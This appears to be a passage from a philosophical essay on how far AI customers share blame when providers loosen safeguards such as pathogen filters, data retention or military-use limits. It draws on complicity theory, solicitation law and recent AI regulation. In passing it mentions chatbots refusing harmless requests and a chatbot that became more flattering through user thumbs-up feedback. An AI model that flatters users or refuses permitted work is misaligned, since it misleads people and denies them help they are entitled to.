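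The defence also depends on knowing who is an adult. In October 2025 the businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and the 12 percent error rate later gave his doubts some support. A stricter age check would also turn away more adults.

A company can respect adults without selling them everything they want. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotica leaves its customers free to buy it elsewhere, and Suleyman said other companies would build what Microsoft would not. The charge of paternalism is more serious when the few providers that control the best models all refuse the same harmless request, because customers then have nowhere else to go.

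## Asking for an exception and adding to demand

A company that loosens a safeguard is to blame for that decision, but its customers may also deserve some blame for their own choices. Most customers only buy a product whose maker tracks what sells. A few ask the company to remove a particular filter, rule or contract term. Asking usually makes a customer more responsible for the result, mainly because people who ask tend to know what they want and how it might harm others. Asking can also lead to a safer result, because a provider that knows why a customer wants a change may find a better solution than the one the customer proposed.

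### What a request does

Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason to act. You can point out a reason that already existed, such as the damage a public row would do to a department's mood. You can also change the facts so that an old reason applies to something new. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a reason to save money. Or you can make a request. If Enoch asks a colleague to read his mediocre draft, the request itself gives the colleague a reason to read it.

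People who make requests want the hearer to recognise that they are trying to give a reason, and to act partly because of that. If a colleague reads the draft only to please a department head who overheard the conversation, the colleague has done what Enoch asked, but the request has not worked as he meant it to. Enoch accepts that requests still rely on a reason the hearer already has, roughly a reason to do what certain people ask within certain limits. A stranger who asked the same favour might give the colleague no reason to do it.

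In these terms, a subscriber resembles the grocer. The payment changes the provider's revenue, and the provider responds because it already wants to earn money. A teacher who reports that a chatbot refused to explain bleach is pointing out a fact, while a hospital that writes "please lift this filter for our poisons unit" is making a request.

Threats belong in the same category as the grocer example. Enoch says that a threat gives its target the same reason as a warning about the same danger, and that it succeeds completely even if the target treats it only as a warning. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, it gave the company more to lose by refusing, much as a mass cancellation would have. Enoch's distinction puts an ultimatum in the same class as a monthly subscription, so we can't use it to judge which customers behave badly. He explains how requests give reasons, which is a separate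 question from when they deserve blame.

His account does explain why some requests should fail. A provider normally has a reason to oblige a paying customer, but it is hard to believe that this reason justifies exposing strangers to serious danger, and the customer can't change that by asking for an exception.

Weltman, in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that requests only reveal relevant information and don't create reasons. If he is right, customers show the provider what they want both when they cancel an account and when they request a waiver, though the request is clearer. Honesty then matters a great deal, because a firm that says it can't follow a data-storage rule, when doing so would only be expensive, misleads the provider about how much the provider would gain by weakening its monitoring.

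### Taking part in a wrong

Christopher Kutz bases accountability on intention instead. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where no single airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) still holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people answer for the harm they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". This conflicts with the ordinary ideas that people are accountable only for harm they made a difference to and only for events they could control.

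For Kutz, people act together when their ideas of a shared goal overlap and each does something meant to contribute to it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, doubts that ordinary buyers meet this test. In his example, Carla buys an embroidered dress from a huge retailer although she knows that child slaves made it. She wants the dress and isn't trying to help the retailer profit or to join other shoppers in signalling demand.

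Katz discusses two philosophers who disagree about the buyer's role. David Schwartz argues that buyers complete the company's activity, since the company does everything else to make a sale. Adrienne Martin argues that each buyer joins a group of customers who together make a difference. Neither argument fits an AI subscription well, because someone who pays for help with essays may have no view about refusals.

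A customer who negotiates the removal of a safeguard is in a different position, because the customer and provider share a plan and each carries out part of it. People who organise a campaign against a filter also share a plan. If dropping the filter was wrong, then under Kutz's principle they would be accountable even if the company would have dropped it anyway.

Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, thinks Kutz's account spreads accountability too widely. She imagines that Manu clears picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby. If he kicks the picnickers' plates about and spits in their salad, Kutz's account seems to make the workmates accountable for that too. By the same reasoning, everyone who campaigned for fewer refusals from an AI company would be accountable if one supporter harassed its staff, which is hard to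 accept.

A theory based on intention also has to deal with people who describe their own intentions generously. Kutz imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab works on technology for the US Defense Department that is likely to be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't psychologically sustain any other view of it. Pauer-Studer objects that people who are good at deceiving themselves may sustain such a view comfortably. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether Miriam's description is coherent, given the institution she works for and what it does.

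Her question is useful when customers say they asked only for privacy. That claim makes sense if they would accept monitoring that kept their files confidential, but it looks much weaker if they reject every kind of monitoring a provider suggests.

### How much a buyer contributes

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The contributor must act voluntarily, and must know, or be in a position to know, both that the act contributes and that the other person is doing wrong. Complicity comes in degrees, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

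blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and how well informed they were. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how necessary the act was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it.

Suppose a provider wrongly drops a safeguard, and the badness is 0.8. This and the other inputs are invented and rated from 0 to 1. A subscriber with a responsibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.00001 scores 0.000004. A large buyer who negotiated the change, with a responsibility of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.5, scores 0.36 if it shares no wrongful purpose and 0.81 if it partly shares one, rated at 0.5. Someone who acted under complete coercion scores zero.

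The second half of the formula partly captures Kutz's principle, because it adds blame for shared purpose however small the contribution. But it adds the same amount whether the wrong is trivial or terrible, which can't be right, so the formula is more useful as a list of things to check than for calculation.

When a provider loosens a safeguard, a customer may contribute to two wrongs: the provider's, if it should have kept the safeguard, and an attacker's, if someone then uses the model to hurt people. Customers are further from the attacker's wrong, which also requires the attacker's free choice. If the provider was right to loosen the safeguard, customers who asked for the change did not contribute to any wrong by the provider.

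Complicity isn't always wrong. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Being complicit means having "a case to answer", and a poisons unit that needs frank information about toxins probably has a good answer.

Ordinary buyers also face a moral objection, but usually a weak one. Katz supposes that a million people buy the dresses and that the retailer would stop stocking them if fewer than 10,000 did. Carla's purchase doesn't affect whether the retailer stocks the dresses, but it is still part of the cause. He compares it to a measure that passes with four votes when three would have been enough, since each of the four voters helped to pass it. He concedes that such a small contribution will not usually make a purchase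 wrong all things considered.

### When asking is a crime

Criminal law can punish some requests even when nothing comes of them. According to *§ 28.01 General Principles*, a person commits solicitation at common law by inviting, requesting, commanding, hiring or encouraging someone else to commit a felony or certain lesser offences. Most American states now have a general solicitation statute, thanks to the influence of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law. If the crime is committed, the person who asked for it may also be guilty as an accomplice. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the Code treats asking as a basis for that guilt separate from aiding.

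In Hawaii, a request counts even if it never arrives, as long as the sender did everything needed to communicate it. New Mexico's legislators left that rule out, and a court there concluded that the message has to reach the intended recipient or a go-between, according to *People v. Saephanh* (2000).

The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Solicitation* gives arguments for and against punishing someone for asking another person to commit a crime. The arguments against are that the crime depends on the other person's free choice, and that someone who asks instead of acting may be too reluctant to be dangerous. The arguments for are that people who recruit others can be cunning, and that the cooperation they create is itself a danger. Hawaii's legislators chose to punish the request because they thought guilt shouldn't depend on whether the other person agrees.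 How much influence the asker actually had is also irrelevant.

The law protects ordinary speech by requiring that the asker intend the crime to happen and that the request be specific enough to match the definition of an offence. Someone who merely preaches that violence is necessary is therefore not covered. The Pennsylvania Statutes likewise require a request for "specific conduct". They also excuse people who completely and voluntarily change their minds and prevent the crime.

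Asking an AI company to lower a filter is not solicitation in this sense if the company may lawfully lower it. The moral comparison is also imperfect, because someone who solicits a crime wants it to happen, while nearly every customer who wants a looser filter would be glad if nobody misused it. But the legal rules suggest judging a request by what the asker knew and wanted, regardless of the provider's reply. Anthropic's refusal, for example, did not make the Pentagon's threat more acceptable. The Pennsylvania defence also has a parallel, since a customer who learns that a waiver is more dangerous than it seemed can ask the provider to restore the safeguard.

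### Five acts compared

| Act | Change the buyer seeks | How it influences the provider | Who bears most of the added risk | Safeguard the buyer offers or accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary subscription | None | Adds revenue | Strangers, if the provider loosens anything | None |
| A public complaint about refusals | Fewer wrongful blocks, or no filter | Points out a problem, often with a request | Strangers | Usually none |
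| A biologist's application for verified access | Fewer limits for one checked user | Request | Strangers | Identity checks and monitoring |
| A bank's objection to data retention | No storage of its prompts by the provider | Request, with a sale at stake | The bank and strangers | Storage it controls, with automated scanning |
| A state's demand backed by threats | No limits beyond the law | Threat | People the state watches or targets | Existing law and political oversight |

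A provider learns almost nothing about a customer's view of refusals from their subscription alone. Someone who publicly complains about a specific safeguard takes some responsibility for what happens to it, good or bad. A report that a chatbot refused a harmless question gives the provider an example it can use to train a better classifier, while someone who calls for the filter to be scrapped is also asking the provider to let dangerous questions through.

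The biologist understands what the filter blocks far better than most people who complain about it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this knowledge makes her more responsible if something goes wrong, but she also does the most to prevent it. She gives the provider her name, institution and purpose, lets it monitor what she does, and doesn't ask it to change the filter for anyone else. If no harm follows, no attacker has committed a wrong in which she could be complicit. She would be at fault if she lied on the application or was careless with her password. An anonymous user who demands the same answers offers the public nothing in return for the extra risk.

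Who bears the risk matters more in the bank's case. If nobody is watching the bank's account, a thief with an employee's login may well attack the bank itself, and a firm is entitled to take some risks with its own property. But the thief might also use the account to attack other people, and the bank can't accept that risk for them. The banks that helped design a replacement with continued scanning have a reasonable answer to this problem, but a bank that wanted zero retention with no replacement would not.

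The state had much more leverage than any bank, because it could punish a refusal as well as stop buying. Greater leverage makes the buyer's contribution larger and the provider's choice less free, so a company that gives in to a serious threat deserves less blame than one that volunteers. If the state had no right to make the threat, it also wronged the provider, whether or not the safeguard was a good one.

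The Pentagon offered the law and the oversight of elected politicians in place of Anthropic's limits. That is more than most customers can offer, but it protects people badly where the law has gaps, and foreigners whom a weapon might hit can't vote. The department also differs from the other four buyers because it wanted to carry out the disputed uses itself. If any of those uses was wrong, the department would be the main wrongdoer and Anthropic, as the supplier, would risk being complicit. If none was wrong, it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to allow them, and the department only needs to justify its threats.

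### Whether the freedom to refuse excuses the customer

Customers could say that an open request is the decent way to seek a change, since the provider can consider it and say no. Silent pressure gives the provider less chance to do so. In April 2025, clicks on a thumbs-up button helped make OpenAI's chatbot more flattering without anyone having to ask for that. And if banks had stopped buying Anthropic's new models without saying why, the company might not have learned that many of them objected to who held the logs rather than to monitoring.

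This is a good argument for asking openly, but it doesn't excuse a harmful request. Blomberg compares a case in which a man called Stringer brings about a killing through another person, Omar, with one in which Stringer fires the gun himself. Blomberg argues that Omar's free choice does not in itself make Stringer any less to blame. Omar is fully to blame as well, and Stringer may have committed a further wrong by corrupting him. If Blomberg is right, a customer who knowingly presses for a dangerous change is no less to blame just because the provider could have refused.

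The provider must also be able to refuse without suffering for it. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* describes the reasons that requests create as in some sense discretionary. A customer who adds "or we will take our business elsewhere" leaves the provider less discretion. Customers are free to leave, and warning the provider first is often kinder, but a customer who gives that warning can't claim to have merely asked.

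When a bank or ministry asks an AI provider for an exception, the people an attacker might harm are not part of the conversation. The provider therefore has to represent their interests to a paying customer. This is easier when the customer has already considered those people and proposes a way to protect them.

### Buyers who don't need to ask

A large buyer can influence a product without asking for changes. Lawford-Smith doubts the power of consumers, but she makes an exception for the few people who buy haute couture. They may have so much influence over designers that they count as planning a wrong together with the designers. Some AI customers are in a similar position. Anthropic's five largest customers, for example, supply an average of about 5 percent of its revenue each. Providers may also try to please buyers they don't have yet, as OpenAI may have done when it dropped its ban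 on military uses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider will weaken a safeguard once customers who account for 10 percent of its revenue prefer a less restrictive rival, and that customers who account for 6 percent already do. A buyer that accounts for another 5 percent can tip the decision by quietly testing the rival's model. A single subscriber could tip it only if the total were already just below 10 percent, so a customer's size matters far more here than whether it makes a request.

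So large buyers can't escape responsibility by keeping quiet, at least when they know how the provider will interpret their spending. Lepora and Goodin call tacit assent to a wrong "connivance", and count it as complicity when it encourages the wrongdoer. A company may learn that a provider, to win its contract, has weakened a protection for third parties. If the company signs without comment, it gives the provider a reason to do the same for the next customer.

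Asking still makes some difference for a buyer of this size. Because a request shows what the buyer wanted, the buyer can't easily plead ignorance later and is more responsible if the change was wrong. But asking also gives the provider a chance to suggest something safer. A buyer that says nothing misses that chance and is still responsible for most of the result, so a company with this much influence does better to tell its provider which safeguards it wants changed and which it wants left alone.

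## Whether buyers may simply pursue their own interests

A business that buys the least restrictive AI model it can find might say that protecting strangers is the government's job. This argument relies on what philosophers call the division of moral labour, in which institutions such as legislatures, courts and regulators secure justice and safety, leaving individuals free to pursue their own aims within the rules. The argument is a good one when institutions do their part, but they have only begun to do so for the most capable AI models.

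### The idea and its limits

John Rawls gave the best-known version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later work. He applied principles of justice to society's main institutions rather than to each private decision. A shopkeeper, for example, doesn't have to ask whether every sale makes society fairer, because taxes and public services can correct the unfairness that builds up over millions of sales. But Rawls also thought that people have a duty to support just institutions, and to help create missing ones if they can do so with little sacrifice. A company that leaves AI safety to the government while lobbying against sensible AI regulation is failing in that duty.

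Thomas Nagel explains in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) why people need such an arrangement. Everyone's life matters equally from an impersonal standpoint, but our own projects and families matter more from a personal one. Good institutions look after the impersonal concern and leave us room for the personal one. Nagel considers a political system legitimate if nobody can reasonably object that it neglects their interests or asks too much of them. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack could object that a market without safeguards neglected their interests. A small firm could object that it was being asked too much if it had to investigate every supplier's safety record.

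In a 2005 debate with Véronique Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler defends the division of moral labour as a way to make room for different values, and denies that it is "an apology for economic self-interest". Munoz-Dardé questions whether equality, which institutions are supposed to secure under this division, has value in itself. Her doubt matters less for AI safeguards, since people can want protection from a pathogen whatever they think about equality.

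G. A. Cohen raised a more relevant objection to Rawls. He argued that good rules achieve less when people seek every advantage within them, as when talented people will work harder only for much higher pay. Buyers can undermine AI rules in a similar way. If they all move to the company that does only what the law requires, regulators need stricter and more detailed rules to get the same protection.

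### Friedman and Heath on self-interest in markets

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers should make as much money as possible for shareholders while obeying the law and ethical custom. He thought a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect collecting a tax and deciding how to use it, without being elected to do so.

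On Friedman's view, a purchasing manager should choose the AI model that serves the firm best. Owners and consumers are freer, because they can spend their own money on any cause they like. Friedman also saw a role for the government, accepting in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that it may sometimes need to act against pollution and other harms to third parties.

The philosopher Joseph Heath asks more of business. His *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) starts from the usual defence of markets, that competition between self-interested people can lead to Pareto-efficient results, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Brennan's review of the book describes Heath's market as a staged competition that includes consumers and has more relaxed moral rules than ordinary life. Tennis players, for example, may exploit an opponent's weak backhand, but they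 may not lie about whether the ball was out.

Heath thinks competitors may pursue their own interests because markets are efficient, so they should not profit from failures that make markets inefficient, such as hidden information or costs that fall on outsiders. Nor, in Heath's view, should they oppose regulation that would correct those failures.

A business can apply this to AI by asking whether it would still prefer a product if it had to pay for all the harm. A faster model, or one whose classifier makes fewer mistakes, easily passes this test. The laxer product in the earlier externality example fails, because the business preferred it only while strangers bore most of the harm. On Heath's view, choosing that product is like winning a point by lying about where the ball landed.

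Buyers can apply this test only as well as their information allows. A consumer on a monthly plan can't estimate the harm and shouldn't be expected to, but a bank with a procurement department can at least ask the provider how many dangerous requests its filters miss. If the bank objects that its competitors will use the laxer model anyway, that is a reason for it to welcome a rule that binds them all.

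Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach permits serious harms even in a perfectly competitive market. If a safeguard costs buyers more than the harm it prevents, dropping it may be efficient but still unfair to strangers who suffer that harm without compensation.

Endörfer and Larue also think that in real markets the approach requires either too much or too little. Part of the difficulty is that correcting one market failure may not improve efficiency if others remain, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). The AI market has several failures, including a small number of leading suppliers and safety that buyers can't see. For instance, if careful customers all abandoned one company over a weak filter, they might leave its largest rival with too little competition.

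A buyer therefore can't be sure that behaving well will make the market more efficient. But most of the objection to the business in the example doesn't depend on any theory of efficiency. The business was saving money by exposing people to a danger they had not agreed to.

### Buyers with a cause

Other customers use their money to make companies more careful, as some did when they moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026. In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), Waheed Hussain argues that such buyers can act wrongly even when their cause is good, because they use economic power, which wealthy people have more of, to settle questions that citizens should settle together as equals. He compares them to a rich person who bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor, which is wrong even if the policy is an improvement.

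Hussain would allow customers to seek social change only as an informal first stage of lawmaking. He sets six conditions, which the protest against OpenAI's Pentagon deal would probably not have met in full:

| Hussain's condition | The protest against OpenAI's deal |
|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Met |
| It serves a reasonable idea of the common good | Met |
| Formal politics has not already addressed the issue | Disputed, because some laws on surveillance exist |
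| A representative and deliberative process guides it | Not met |
| It produces standards and arguments that could support a law | Partly met |
| It raises awareness and, if necessary, seeks a place on the legislative agenda | Met at least in part |

People who buy on price and quality don't have to meet any of these conditions. Hussain exempts them because markets need information about their preferences to make people better off. A bank could therefore decide, without consulting anyone, to use the model that refuses least, while people who left OpenAI over surveillance would have to justify themselves to their fellow citizens. The conditions would also apply to people who boycott a cautious chatbot out of a belief in free expression, since they are trying to change society too.

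Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, consider this exemption indefensible. Under it, a buyer who violated Hussain's conditions could fix the violation simply by becoming selfish. Hussain also admits that ordinary purchases transform society, so his reason for restricting ethical buyers applies to all buyers. And purchases don't reliably make people better off when they impose severe costs on outsiders, such as polluted drinking water. A preference for weak pathogen filters could impose such costs, so Hussain's own argument does little to justify exempting it.

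MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend market pressure in *Ethical Consumerism*, and Matsuo (2023) explains their reply to Hussain in detail in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?*. MacDonald and Barry think Hussain is too optimistic about formal politics, where companies already use lobbying, donations and advertising to get their way. Customers who act together can offset some of that power. Unlike a bribe, a boycott doesn't corrupt an official, and customers who demand more than the legal minimum don't overturn any law. Legislatures seldom resolve complex problems by addressing them once, so Hussain's third condition gives buyers little guidance.

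MacDonald and Barry do set limits on buyers, who should question their own information, look for more if it is easy to find, and hold back if they can't find good grounds for acting. The first people to leave ChatGPT had little information, since they were reacting to an announcement of a classified contract. But cancelling a subscription does little damage to a large company and is easy to reverse. On Matsuo's view, campaigners should also be open about whom they represent and avoid disproportionate harm. Those duties would apply more strongly to someone organising a boycott than to someone joining it.

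In *Democratic Ethical Consumption and Social Justice*, Albertsen (2022) shares part of Hussain's concern. He concedes that several of the six conditions are too strict, but suggests that people should prefer a democratic decision when it would work at least as well as private pressure, or when they can't tell which would work better. For AI, this is a reason to want laws on surveillance or pathogen filters instead of relying on customers' consciences, but it doesn't justify ignoring the problem until legislators act.

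Hassoun argues in *Consumption and Social Change* that people living under just institutions may generally buy what they like if they follow the rules. Without such institutions, they face significant moral constraints, but they may still promote change that is really for the better. In her view, if a label for sustainable wood increased deforestation, believing in the label would not make it right for buyers to support it. A customer who switches to a "safer" AI company likewise needs some evidence that the company is safer.

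### How much the law does now

If Hassoun is right, the next thing to establish is what the law already requires of AI developers. The main laws work mostly through disclosure, and two of the four below have yet to take effect:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties on the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
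| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company just above that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Under the EU Act, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

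California lets each developer write its own safety framework. The developer has to follow the framework, but can change it by publishing the new version with a justification. So a company could weaken a commitment because customers disliked it, and still comply with the law by saying why. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version negotiated with the governor dropped the ban. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), which should make it harder for companies to ignore their own frameworks.

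The EU comes closest to providing the regulation that would let buyers simply pursue their own interests, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks as well as disclose them. But even the EU sets no limit on how many dangerous requests a classifier may miss. American federal agencies have sometimes acted more forcefully, as when export controls took Fable 5 off the market, but buyers can't tell from case-by-case interventions which products are acceptable.

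Revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a smaller company could sell a permissive model without the duties New York imposes on larger ones. A buyer who chose that company because it had fewer safeguards could not claim that the state was protecting the public from the consequences.

How freely buyers may pursue their own interests depends on the safeguard. Adults who want erotica or fewer lectures pose almost no risk to strangers, so they may pursue those interests even if no law protects others. A hospital handling patient data can largely rely on privacy law, which sets rules for it and its suppliers. But the law leaves most decisions about filters against pathogens and cyberattacks to the provider. A large buyer that wants those filters weakened should consider the people they protect, and it has a reason to support rules that would relieve it of that responsibility.

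### When the buyer is the government

A defence ministry can make a stronger claim than a bank because it answers to elected leaders and can argue that the public has already decided, through the law, what its armed forces can do. Hussain's argument seems to support this claim, since a company that refuses to allow lawful surveillance is using its market power to promote a disputed view of the common good. Friedman's complaint about unelected managers seems to support it too.

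This gives the ministry good reason to insist on "all lawful uses" as a condition of buying, but no right to the supplier's agreement. A democratic legislature may make rules for everyone, but a citizen who obeys them may still decline a particular job. An engineer who won't work on weapons, for example, isn't overruling Parliament. Anthropic's refusal wasn't a veto either, since the Pentagon could buy from other companies. If one supplier controlled a technology the country needed to survive, the state would have a better case for compelling it to sell, under a law that limited the compulsion.

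It also matters what the legislature has decided. If Congress had debated AI profiling of Americans and voted to allow it, a supplier that forbade it would be opposing a democratic decision. But the practice might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it. Anthropic said that its limit on surveillance addressed this kind of gap in the law. Albertsen's principle suggests treating such a limit as a stopgap that loses much of its justification once legislators have considered the problem properly.

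The ministry's case weakens further when the government writes the rules meant to restrain it. The division of moral labour depends on the institution that sets the limits being separate from the person pursuing the goal. Congress and the courts are separate enough from the Pentagon to supply real limits. But the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy, which it can rewrite. So when the Pentagon promises to stay within the law, it is partly promising to follow rules it can change. A contract can reduce this problem by fixing the rules as they stood at signing, as OpenAI says its agreement does.

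The new AI laws do little to fill the gap. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Courts can still enforce constitutional rights, but people may struggle to learn that they have a case when the work is classified, and people abroad may have no access to those courts. A ministry that wants the law to be the only limit should therefore be able to identify a limit that someone outside the ministry wrote and can enforce.

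## Responsibility that comes from taking part in a market

Rawls's division of labour lets people pursue their own aims within fair institutions, but Risse (2011) points out that the same people, as citizens, have to keep those institutions fair. He makes this point in a review of *Responsibility for Justice*, in which the political theorist Iris Marion Young asked what people should do when institutions fall short. She argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. If she is right, buying an AI model can create duties even for a customer who never asked for a weaker safeguard and isn't complicit in anyone's wrongdoing.

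### Fault and participation

Young calls her account the social connection model. She set it out in an article, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), and developed it in the 2011 book. She contrasts it with the liability model, which courts and most other people use. Under that model, a person is responsible for a harm if their action caused it, they acted voluntarily, and they knew enough about the situation.

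Her main example is the clothing industry. In a shorter version of the article (Young, 2005), she describes garment workers, some of them 13 or 14 years old, who work 10 to 16 hours a day in hot factories with blocked exits. Long chains of companies separate them from the people who wear the clothes. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought Philippine clothing through an importer, which dealt with an exporter, which hired a contractor, which used smaller factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner near insolvency may be right that rivals would undercut him if he paid more.

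Young still wants courts to punish owners who break labour law. But she doubts that punishment would end the abuse, because for every factory that closed, two more would probably open elsewhere. Her model differs from liability in five ways:

| | Liability | Social connection | In the clothing industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, as distinct from everyone else | Everyone whose actions feed the process | Convicting a violent manager doesn't free retailers or shoppers of responsibility |
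| Normal practice | An acceptable baseline | Possibly part of the problem | Big brands typically spend more on advertising than on garment workers' pay |
| Time | Mostly the past | Mostly the future | The abuse continues, so reform matters more than compensation |
| Individual shares | Each agent answers for its own act | People share responsibility and can't isolate their own part | No shopper can tell which worker a purchase affected |
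| How to meet it | Punishment or compensation | Joint action | One shopper's boycott changes nothing, but a campaign may |

Young uses "responsible" here in the sense that a teacher has responsibilities, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. Victims can have such responsibilities too. Garment workers, for example, have the strongest interest in reform and know the factories best, although they may need support from abroad to organise safely.

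### Whether the model fits AI buyers

In the AI market, too, a start-up that resells a model can blame the provider's terms, the provider can blame its rivals, and customers can say they only bought what was on sale. Nobody can show which subscription led a provider to weaken a filter.

The provider's decision is much easier to trace than the buyers' diffuse contribution. Browne (2024) suggests in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice* that untraceability could be the defining feature of the injustices Young had in mind. On that strict definition, a provider that lowers a threshold while knowing how many dangerous requests will get through is at fault in the ordinary sense, and only the buyers' contribution would be structural.

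It is harder to say whether the harm is an injustice in Young's sense. She defines structural injustice as a process that puts large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or abundance. Garment workers are such a group. An engineered pathogen could kill anyone, including the staff and customers of the company whose filter failed. Even a serious risk doesn't meet Young's definition if it is spread evenly over the public, because it doesn't put one group at a disadvantage to another.

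Someone could bring such a risk under her model by showing that it isn't spread evenly. People without good healthcare would probably suffer more in an epidemic, and a small charity can't defend itself against hackers as well as a bank can. This would need evidence for each kind of harm. Someone could also argue that a few companies and their largest customers dominate everyone else by deciding how much danger the public must live with. But that is a complaint about who decides, and it would apply even to a company with excellent filters.

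For pathogen filters, adding a separate principle is simpler: nobody may expose others to serious danger for their own gain without a good justification. This principle would explain why buyers should do something about the risk. Young's model would then help only with dividing the work.

Her definition already covers other AI harms. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women and girls, and a government that profiles millions of people gains power over them.

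Researchers have applied Young's ideas to other parts of AI. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) examines why inequality persists in areas such as lending and housing even though the law bans discrimination there. An algorithm's predictions can contribute to a chain of events that is unjust as a whole, although nobody is to blame at any one step. The paper therefore models ways to change what happens after a prediction as well as the prediction itself. A comparable measure against AI misuse would be to have companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, which would make a dangerous answer from a chatbot less useful.

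*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is more relevant to customer demand because it concerns the tests that companies use to advertise their models. It argues that individual wrongdoing doesn't fully explain what is wrong with AI benchmarking, and that powerful organisations could change the unjust structures behind it but fail to.

### What five kinds of buyer would have to do

In her book, Young gives four considerations, or parameters, for deciding how much each participant should do. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, list them as how much power people have, how much the injustice privileges them, how much interest they have in ending it, and how well they can work with others. These are rough judgements for typical AI buyers:

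| Buyer | Power over safeguards | Privilege | Interest in better safeguards | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | High, through contracts | Large savings from automation | Strong on fraud and hacking, weaker on pathogens | High, through trade bodies |
| Hospital | Low, though its doctors have credibility | Moderate, and patients share it | Strong, because it treats victims and hackers target it | High, through medical associations |
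| Start-up reselling a model | Low over the model, high over its own product | Its whole business depends on the model | Mixed, because loose limits attract users but scandals drive them away | Low to moderate |
| Individual subscriber | Almost none | Small | The same as any member of the public | Low alone, higher in a union or consumer group |
| Defence ministry | Very high | Military advantage | Mixed, because it protects the public but wants few limits on itself | High, through other agencies and allies |

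Young thinks people can meet this kind of responsibility only by acting together, so a customer would not meet it just by choosing a careful supplier.

The large bank has already shown that it can organise. More than 100 big customers helped Anthropic redesign its data-storage rule, mainly to protect their own files. Under Young's model, they would have to use the same influence on behalf of people who had no say in it. They could jointly ask every provider to publish the share of dangerous requests its filters miss, and pay for an independent audit. If an audit cost $1 million (an invented figure), 100 banks could split it and pay $10,000 each. They could also lobby for a law requiring such audits, so that no bank could save money by refusing to contribute.

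A hospital has less money to offer but knows more about which medical questions are dangerous. Its toxicologists could collect clinical questions that filters wrongly blocked, and separate those anyone can safely ask from those only verified staff should ask. A medical association could then give the collection to all the providers to train their classifiers. Similarly, Young reports that employers' monitoring schemes in the clothing industry often failed if they gave workers no meaningful part.

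The start-up is in much the same position as a small clothing contractor, because it may lose users to a laxer rival if it turns on a strict filter. Young notes that people often defend legal labour standards by saying they protect decent employers from being undersold. For the same reason, the start-up should support minimum rules for everyone who resells AI models, and work with other developers on a common way to report misuse. In the meantime, it can tell its provider about a suspicious user instead of quietly closing the account.

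An individual subscriber has the least to do. McKeown argues in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that an individual's responsibility for justice involves taking part in global civil society. Joining a consumer group that campaigns on AI, or raising the subject in a trade union, would count. Cancelling a subscription without telling anyone would achieve very little. Young accepts that most people contribute to far more injustices than they could work on, so someone who already campaigns for better housing may reasonably leave AI to others.

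A defence ministry can do the most. It could ask the legislature for binding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and let outside inspectors with security clearance check whether it keeps to them. It could also pay for safety tests and share the results with civilian buyers. But if it orders wrongful surveillance, it is directly at fault, and Young's idea of shared responsibility should not lessen its blame.

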